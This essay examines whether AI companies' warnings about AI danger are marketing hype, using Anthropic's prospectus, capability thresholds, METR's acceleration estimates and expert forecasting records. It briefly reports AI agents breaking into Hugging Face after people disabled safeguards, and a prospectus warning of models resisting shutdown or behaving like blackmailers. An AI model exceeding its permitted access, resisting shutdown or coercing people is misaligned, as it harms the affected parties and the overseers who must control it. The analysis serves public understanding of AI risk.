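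Warnings can also lead to laws. Regulatory capture happens when the rules for an industry come to serve its established companies, for instance by imposing costs that only they can afford. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That would be a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose half of it. Jones writes that when AI companies call for regulation, the public starts to suspect them of trying to burden their rivals. According to GZERO Media, companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres would gain if everybody slowed down, even without a law.

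The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic has argued for state and federal rules on transparency. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because a company that believed its own warnings would also ask for rules. The content of a proposal is better evidence, since a law that exempts small developers, for example, gives large ones no advantage over them. Anyone lobbying for burdensome federal rules had also achieved little by November 2026, when the Trump administration was still encouraging AI companies to police themselves, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

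Finally, talk of future catastrophe may draw attention away from present harms. The British magazine Prospect lists harms such as intellectual property theft, data centres' energy use and job losses. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that people who build regulations around a "future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the social scientist Hannes Cools similarly objected in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that talk of an AI acting on its own shifted blame away from the company, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Cools is right that people made that decision, but a company can be to blame for a system that is also dangerous.

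### How "criti-hype" changed its meaning

Critics who make this charge often use the word "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that accepts, and so spreads, its makers' inflated claims about its power. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, and Vice later applied it to predictions of AI doom. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is developing technology that is amazingly good at making people buy things. Doctorow mocks this as a "mind-control ray", and critics who denounce Meta for controlling minds are repeating its sales pitch.

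Vinsel was complaining about outside critics, who may be sincere. He criticised them again in a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises. He wrote that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology tend to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of what is hurting people now.

Critics made a similar objection to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. The letter asked developers to pause the training of large language models for six months and raised the possibility of human extinction. According to TRT World, the most notable criticism came from the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Gebru's institute objected that the letter frightened people while marketing the tools as too powerful. The Future of Life Institute was not selling a language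 model, though TRT World points out that Elon Musk had given it $10 million.

Jones defines criti-hype differently, as exaggerated self-criticism that technology companies use to promote their own power. Unlike Vinsel's definition, his requires a seller with a motive. Both definitions assume that the claims about the technology are inflated, so neither covers a critic who repeats a developer's accurate claim about a model. Whether a claim is inflated has to be established with evidence about the technology itself.

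### Lies, convenient beliefs and loud headlines

Accusations of hype often combine several explanations. Companies may issue warnings that their own staff know to be exaggerated. They may believe whatever suits them. Or they may be sincere, but the public hears mostly from whoever makes the most alarming claims, because the press and the market reward those people. GZERO Media combines the first two explanations when it calls the rhetoric of AI leaders exaggerated "in some cases subconsciously and in others strategically". Prospect says the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

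To prove that a company lied, an accuser would need private documents in which it rated the danger lower than it did in public. A sincere belief shaped by self-interest is harder to detect, because private notes would match public statements. The evidence would be a pattern of errors that favour the speaker's interests, and it would be stronger if people with less at stake made better forecasts. To show that the press and the market select the strongest claims, one would compare what the warners said with what reporters repeated, and check whether milder statements received less attention. In an early case, headlines about GPT-2 left out OpenAI's uncertainty.

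Marketing cannot explain where the fear of advanced AI came from. In 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which warns that AI could destroy humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Marketing may still help explain why some warnings reach a larger audience than others.

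### The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at about 10 percent or more. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

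Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher set off such a debate by repeating warnings others had voiced for years. It was also dismayed that reporters had asked so little about where the claims came from and had assumed that the people building the technology must know best. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the magazine that many kinds of expertise were needed "to counter the power being amassed by tech companies". Jones complained that journalists repeated the round percentages and seldom asked for evidence. GZERO Media reports that when someone did press Coxon on how AI would end humanity, he mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree that took down critical infrastructure. It thought that either could kill people but that neither would end civilisation.

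The episode supports the view that the press favors alarming claims. Coxon's message was old, and it came with no new evidence that would explain the size of the response. But people were also readier to listen because AI agents had broken into a real company's systems in July, and the press had already covered the break-in in dramatic terms. The computer scientist Cal Newport collected examples, including a *Wall Street Journal* description of the break-in as "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and an Associated Press report that alluded to *The Terminator*. Readers who had seen that coverage had some reason to take a warning from inside a laboratory more seriously than they would have a year earlier.

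The critics also accept more of the warnings than their rhetoric suggests. GZERO Media, Prospect and Jones all reject the predictions of extinction but accept that AI could help people attack computer systems or make biological weapons, though Prospect thinks the weapons could be hard to make in practice. These are forms of misuse, which OpenAI also warned about with GPT-2. So even if the predictions of extinction are hype, most of the argument about misuse remains.

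President Trump attributed a different motive to the people asking for regulation. According to GZERO Media, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and said that their proposals favoured China. Some critics thus saw the warnings as advertising for American AI companies, while the president saw them as sabotage of the same industry. Critics can easily allege a motive, and without evidence of what the people giving the warnings privately believed, there is little reason to prefer either explanation.

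### Whether the warnings cost anything

A warning that costs the speaker money is better evidence of sincerity than a free one, because someone who did not believe it would have a reason to keep quiet. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, applied this reasoning to the researchers' statements in September, writing, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." Politicians were using the statements to call for hearings and for pauses in data-centre construction, while the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. He thought the warnings could damage both share offerings.

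The argument works well for Coxon, who was not carrying out company strategy when he resigned in public, but less well for Amodei, who chose to publish his essay while his company was preparing to go public. A marketing campaign can also fail, so a bad result does not show what anyone intended. Kantrowitz and GZERO Media disagree about whether a slowdown would hurt the companies at all. A company that cannot build data centres fast enough loses little when everyone waits, but one that could have kept growing loses revenue. Kantrowitz also acknowledges that whistleblowers can gain from speaking out, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that lobby against AI, but he does not think this invalidates what they say.

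Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to future shareholders, shows how hard it can be to infer a motive from a warning. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist being shut down. In the version that Reuters reviewed, risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body, against 48 for the description of the business. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer and listed in June, had given risks about 38 of 277 pages. Anthropic also claims in its prospectus that AI could reshape the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. The warnings do appear alongside a sales pitch here, as the critics would predict.

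But a company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose risks, since investors who lose money may sue over a risk it left out. The number of pages is therefore poor evidence of either candour or salesmanship. Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down "quite a lot". He wrote that it mentioned existential risk only briefly because Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If Anthropic's managers believed that fear attracts shareholders, they would probably have said more about it. Anthropic also needs business customers to cover its costs, as The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* explains, and fear is not an obvious way to win them. A company choosing software for its accounts department has little reason to prefer a product whose maker warns of conduct "resembling blackmail".

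Anthropic's decision to weaken a safety commitment lends the charge more support. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, which committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. In February 2026 it loosened this commitment. It would no longer stop work on a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets these dates beside the company's valuation, which was around $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it loosened it. By the end of May 2026 the valuation was $965 billion. Anthropic confirmed on 1 June that it had filed to go public, and later warned that the technology might be becoming too dangerous to keep building.

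Tech Trenches does not claim that the rising valuation caused the change of policy. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Someone who sincerely feared AI could accept that reasoning, because a pause by one careful company may let a careless one take the lead. Still, the change means that Anthropic gives up less when it issues a warning, since it can now describe a model as dangerous and continue to develop it. Amodei's proposal in September has the same structure. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

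Spending on safety is another possible test of whether a company believes its own warnings. In October 2026 Anthropic said that safety work had used about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. That looks small for a company that warns of existential risk. But computing power is an incomplete measure, because some safety work mainly needs people, and Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure for total spending on safety.

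### The incentive to understate

A developer can also gain by playing down a danger. Several companies have adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. A developer takes on these duties when it announces that a model has crossed a threshold, and it usually decides for itself whether that has happened.

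One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version faster. The company would reach the threshold when its AI sped up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Such measures cost money and can slow researchers down. Anthropic also writes the threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

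In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It gave a fuller private version to the evaluation group METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

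METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

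A charge of lying requires comparing private statements with public ones, and this comparison went against the critics. If Anthropic had been inflating the danger, its private report should have been less alarming than the public one. Instead, the public version left out a doubt that would have made readers more worried. This result covers only one claim by one company, and it can't settle whether people such as Hubinger exaggerate the risk of extinction. It does show that a company can warn strongly about AI in general while being reassuring about its own position.

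METR then published its own estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause. Its best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

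Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also gave reasons why it might be overstating the effect. The speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to the messier parts of research. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper. METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

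Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a road map for going faster. Both reasons may be true, but safety and commercial advantage called for the same redactions, so it is hard to tell from them which mattered more.

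METR's figure of 1.9 did not disprove Anthropic's August statement, since it came later and is below 2. But the company's position became harder to defend within days, when it released a model called Mythos 5.2. In a post on the release, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the company repeated the calculation 100 times with variations, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Anthropic still said it believed the model did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz objected that the company could not say so with confidence, since the interval included 2.

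The day after the release, Anthropic updated its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. The policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not judged any current model to be past the threshold.

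Anthropic had been less reserved elsewhere. In a blog post about AI that improves itself, it reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. More code does not mean proportionally more research, but METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues dispute this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold gain in productivity while giving almost no public details of the survey behind it. These figures measure different things and could all be accurate. Even so, Anthropic gave the impressive number in a blog post and the cautious one in a report where a higher number would have brought new duties.

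However, not all of the company's interests favoured caution. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it cannot do so. An investor might therefore welcome a doubling in speed, even though it would oblige the security team to do more work. This makes it difficult to say whether Anthropic's interests as a whole favoured a higher or a lower estimate.

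Some evidence suggests that people at Anthropic have an inflated view of their own work. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while test scores were rising only about twice as fast as before. Faster work on individual tasks need not speed up the whole company by the same factor, but a gap this large suggests that employees overestimated their gains to some extent. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its survey was small and people find it hard to judge their own gains.

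Outsiders also erred, by underestimating the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The companies had been describing faster progress all along. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the people with a financial interest were more accurate on this question than some people without one.

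### When a motive should lower trust

Someone with a motive to make a claim might make it whether or not it is true, so a motive can make the claim much weaker evidence. But it cannot show that the claim is false. If it could, the same argument would refute the other side, since Jensen Huang, who opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. A simple calculation shows how much a motive can weaken the evidence.

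Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. An evaluator with nothing to gain issues warnings for 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 8 of the 80 safe ones. Since 16 of its 24 warnings are correct, a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to 67 percent. Now suppose that a company that profits from alarm issues warnings for 18 of the dangerous models and 48 of the safe ones. Only 18 of its 66 warnings are correct, so a warning raises the chance to just 27 percent. The company's motive makes its warnings much weaker evidence of danger, but they would be evidence of safety only if the company warned about a larger share of the safe models than of the dangerous ones.

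The discount applies to the company's word, not to evidence that others can examine. Hubinger's 10 percent rests almost entirely on his word. Kantrowitz calls such numbers guesswork, and no outsider can rerun a calculation to test them, so it is reasonable to ask what the speaker and his employer stand to gain. Readers need much less trust when independent researchers can repeat a test. METR's estimate falls in between, because an outside group made it, but from data that the public cannot see.

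The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Anthropic would have to tighten its security once it crossed its threshold, so it had a reason to say "not yet" whether or not that was true. Its later statement that it had met the threshold ran against that interest, which is a reason to believe it more than the earlier denial.

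## The case that a warning can be right before the capability is visible

A financial motive makes a company's word less reliable, but it does not affect evidence that outsiders can check. The main defence of the GPT-2 warning relies on evidence of this kind about how language models improve as developers enlarge them. If researchers can measure the improvement, they can anticipate a dangerous capability before any model has it. Preparing for it takes time, because people have to build detectors, repair software or pass laws. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them. If people wait for visible harm before they warn, the model that causes it will already be in circulation and the defences will not be ready. In 2019 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s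 new AI model?*

The argument is strongest for published weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add filters or withdraw the model when trouble starts, so a delay in warning does less harm, though the company cannot undo what users have already done.

### Four models and a trend

GPT-2 was a series of four models, the largest with about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. By comparing them, researchers could see how much performance improved with size and estimate what a still larger model would do. In *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, Clark wrote that the team that built GPT-2 had watched performance climb from the smallest model to the largest. They had also begun parallel research on what the field later called scaling laws, which describe how language models improve regularly as developers give them more parameters, data and computing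 power. When the team looked at GPT-2, Clark wrote, they "saw all the successors to it" that more scaling could produce. GPT-3 and ChatGPT were among those successors.

In its 2019 post, OpenAI gave a reason to expect the trend to continue. It hypothesized that a model that predicts text better should also get better at answering questions and translating sentences, because these tasks are special cases of predicting text. GPT-2's results fitted this hypothesis. The model had trained only to predict the next word, yet by Clark's count it set records on seven of the eight tasks the team tried, without any tuning for them. The same reasoning gives grounds for worry, because a model that predicts text better should also get better at writing phishing emails.

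But an extrapolation depends on what one measures. In Cornell's follow-up survey, done after the February 2019 announcement, the last increase in model size raised the credibility score much less than the one before it. Anyone who extended that line would have expected larger models to be barely more convincing. The test may partly explain this, since some readers in Cornell's earlier study had doubted even real newspaper articles, which left little room for a model to improve. Still, when OpenAI warned about deception that February, it had no curve showing that deception rose with size. It had to assume that models better at predicting text would also be better at deceiving people.

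### How early a warning has to come

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hypothetical harmful ability doubles every 4 months and that society needs 18 months to prepare for it. Eighteen months is 4.5 doublings, which multiply the ability by about 23, so the warning is due when the ability is about 1/23 of the harmful level. If an AI agent became dangerous once it could finish a 23-hour task alone, the warning would be due when it could finish a task of about one hour. A sceptic who tested the agent at that point would correctly find that agent harmless.

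Suppose the ability actually doubles every 7 months. The same 4.5 doublings take 31.5 months, so the harm arrives 13.5 months after the forecaster expected it. The warning looks false for more than a year, although the forecaster was right about the danger.

Underestimating how fast an ability grows is worse for anyone trying to prepare than overestimating it. A forecaster who expects the ability to double every 7 months, and who needs about 18 months to prepare, will wait until it is about a sixth of the harmful level. If it doubles every 4 months instead, it will reach that level about 10 months later, when the preparations are little more than half finished.

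| Doubling time the forecaster assumes | True doubling time | Ability at the warning, as a share of the harmful level | Time until harm | Compared with the 18 months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 1/23 | 18 months | On time |
| 4 months | 7 months | 1/23 | 31.5 months | 13.5 months to spare |
| 7 months | 4 months | 1/6 | 10.3 months | 7.7 months short |

The level at which the ability becomes harmful is also a guess. If it is four times as high as the forecaster thought, reaching it takes two more doublings, or 14 months at the slower rate.

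During the wait, outsiders cannot tell a slow trend from a stopped one unless somebody keeps measuring it. In 2019 OpenAI asked governments to track AI's effects and spread and to measure the progress of its capabilities, and five years later Clark wrote that he was still confident about this recommendation. With regular measurements, a forecaster who began by assuming 4 months could correct the figure to 7 long before the 18 months had passed, and could tell people the date had moved.

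### Clark's verdict on the predictions

By 2024 Clark was working at Anthropic, which he had helped to found. He said that all four malicious uses OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. He thought the risks the team had seen as imminent and significant had been further away and, at least so far, less significant. People were using AI for these purposes, but in his view "the internet still has integrity".

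He thought the most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI had not listed. OpenAI had been looking for malicious uses, but people were filling the web with low-grade text to make money, without meaning any particular harm.

Clark also explained why the timing was wrong. He and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" with their own skill and resources would do with the technology, but very few such groups exist, even among intelligence agencies. The more annoying and disruptive uses spread only when companies offered simple interfaces such as ChatGPT. He saw that people also abused synthetic images more once easy websites and programs for making them appeared. This is a serious problem for the extrapolation argument, because even a perfect forecast of how well models would write would have given the wrong date. Misuse also depended on someone making the models easy to use, which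 fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a capability and its deployment.

Clark concluded from this that people who understand the technology and forecast AI risks will be right that something will happen at some point, but have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. He compared them to a trader who is right about a market but runs out of money before prices move. He also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to justify its list. For example, it had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had never tested impersonation. He argued that uncertain forecasts are a weak basis for strict regulation.

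Clark was judging his own work, and his claim that everything on the list happened is generous. The four uses are so broad that a few cases anywhere in the world would confirm each one, and he gave no figures for any of them. His admissions about timing and significance are more credible because they made him and his former colleagues look worse.

### Why there may be no clear sign

Clark concluded that forecasters should be humbler about dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky had similar doubts about dates but reached a more urgent conclusion. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* announced his essay sixteen months before GPT-2. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can, rather than the misuse of text generators,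 but people often make the same argument about other AI dangers.

Yudkowsky begins *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students answered a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did not react or report the smoke, even when they were coughing. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm and then takes everybody else's calm as reassurance. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

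Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm. His first reason is that even leading inventors have misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi said he was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised one. People further from the work know even less, because the timing of a breakthrough depends on the best-informed group, not the average expert.

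His next reason is that researchers judge how far off a capability is by how hard their work feels, even though their tools keep improving. He guessed that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. He also thought that critics could always explain a milestone away. When a computer beats the world chess champion, for example, they can conclude that chess was easier than it looked, and to some extent they will be right.

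He therefore thinks it is a mistake to put off work on AI safety until the danger is clear. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, nobody would say it was too early to start thinking about it.

The two inventors are poor evidence of how often experts make this mistake, because Yudkowsky chose them for being wrong. He concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was, but he claims that the forecasters could not tell the two situations apart. One reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, so it is not a mistake to expect twenty more even just before the last roll.

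Another reader objected that builders install fire alarms because fires are common and everyone has seen one, whereas nobody has seen an AGI. A third pointed out that people obey alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, so researchers might pick a somewhat arbitrary milestone and practise responding to it. OpenAI made a similar argument for practising publication norms on GPT-2, and companies have since tried to use capability thresholds as alarms. But the dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI research supports Yudkowsky, because METR and the company disagreed despite looking at much the same evidence.

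His argument applies less well to the misuses that worried OpenAI. Fraud and spam begin small and leave victims who complain, so defenders get signs before the damage is large. An engineered epidemic might give no comparable notice. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case from scaling, which depends on researchers being able to extend a curve and name a date that others can check. If nobody can forecast beyond a year or two, as Yudkowsky believes, it may still make sense to prepare, but no particular warning deserves credit for its timing.

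### The record of expert forecasts

Sceptics make forecasts too. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One doubted that a robot could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was confident that no system would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles on which GPT-2 later set a record. The best results at the time were between 50 and 60 percent.

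A paper finished within weeks reported scores of up to 70 percent. It probably used different puzzles from OpenAI's, since OpenAI gave a lower figure as the record before GPT-2. When Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017, the forecast had about a year left. GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent, but only after the two years had ended, so the forecast was correct.

Larger studies show sceptics doing worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them specialists and others superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that specialists had given a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists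 had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about all technology.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so the result is not specific to AI. It still favours extending the trend, as GPT-2's developers did, over the intuition that progress must soon slow down.

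Experts made a similar error more recently. At the end of 2025, the median expert in another Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the best AI system to score 14 percent in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader cautioned that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

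In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task an AI system would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

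In the same survey, the median expert predicted that AGI would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The errors on tests are some reason to suspect this date is too late. But the institute's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is far more than scoring well on programming tasks.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on some tests but not all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests computer hacking. Based on the reasons respondents gave, Epoch AI guessed that some had relied on a sense that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress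 in 2026*, the survey's organisers add that people underestimated the growth of AI revenue in 2025 and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

Forecasts about biology were wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. Most did not expect AI to match a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

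Forecasters erred the other way when predicting laboratory results, overestimating how much AI would help real beginners. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27 percent of beginners with AI to finish three core tasks, but only about 5 percent did. Virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 40 percent, while superforecasters predicted 16 percent.

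In several of these studies, people underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but in the laboratory study they overestimated how much it would help the people using it. Clark's account of GPT-2 is similar, in that models improved as the team foresaw, but misuse came later and mattered less than it expected. The studies support the defenders on the growth of capabilities and the sceptics on how much harm follows from a given capability. They do not show whom to trust about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

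### When "right but early" is an excuse

The strongest objection to this argument is that any failed warning can be defended as "right but early". Someone who predicted in 2019 that text generators would wreck public debate by 2021 could say in 2026 that the damage was only delayed, and could say so again in 2030. They could even use the lead-time calculation to explain any delay by assuming a longer doubling time.

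A defender can reply by accepting a stricter rule. A warning earns credit only if the person who gives it explains how the harm would come about, gives a range of dates and names a result that would count against it. Being unsure of the doubling time is no obstacle. In the example above, a forecaster who thinks it lies between 4 and 7 months can announce that the harm will come in 18 to 31.5 months. If three years pass without it, the forecaster has to concede that the ability stopped growing, that the harmful level was higher than expected or that the account of the harm was wrong. (Precautions may also have prevented the harm, which makes a failed forecast harder to judge.)

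By this rule, OpenAI deserves the most credit for its forecast about the models themselves. It explained why performance should improve with more data and computing power, and a larger model that did no better would have counted against the forecast. Larger models did better, but OpenAI gave no dates and did not say how large the improvement would be, so even here it predicted only the direction of change.

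Its warning about misuse does much worse. OpenAI suggested that the harm would come from such technologies making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper, but it did not show that the cost of writing was holding propagandists back, which Delip Rao disputed. The post also gives no dates, and the one or two years Clark mentioned in an interview that week look too short given his own later account.

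OpenAI also didn't say in advance what result would count against its warning. It promised only to return to the question after six months. When it released the full model in November, it acted as though the lack of misuse counted against the warning.

Most of the sceptics of 2019 would fail the same rule. Anima Anandkumar gave no date for the risks she considered far away. Zachary Lipton was more specific, saying that other laboratories might have matched GPT-2 within a month or two. The replications OpenAI knew of by August support his view that others could match it, but do not show how quickly they could have done so. The researcher who answered Yudkowsky about Winograd schemas named a test, a score and a deadline, and so came closer to meeting the rule than either side did over GPT-2.

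## Whether the harms predicted for GPT-2 arrived

People have now used language models for all four of the harmful purposes that OpenAI listed in 2019. It is harder to say how often they do this and how much the models help.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish reports on accounts they have banned. The companies can read what their customers type, so they know more than outsiders about how an operation used a model, but they see only their own services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for covert online campaigns emphasises Chinese open-weight models, which operators run on their own computers. Developers cannot monitor that use. The same has been true of GPT-2 since OpenAI published its weights, so nobody knows how often people have misused it. The cases the companies report involve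 Anthropic's Claude and ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched three years after it released the full GPT-2.

### Misleading news articles

Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested whether articles by GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, changed readers' opinions. The Cornell surveys of 2019 had not tested this for GPT-2. Goldstein and colleagues took articles from real covert propaganda campaigns, had GPT-3 write new ones on the same themes, and surveyed about 8,200 Americans. Among people who had read no article on the subject, 24 percent agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version and 47 percent of those who read the original. When a person removed the weaker outputs, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals.

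A model released little more than a year after the GPT-2 announcement could write propaganda of roughly professional quality, which supports OpenAI's forecast about capability. But this doesn't show that propagandists gained much. They already had writers who were just as persuasive, so the gain available to them was cheaper text.

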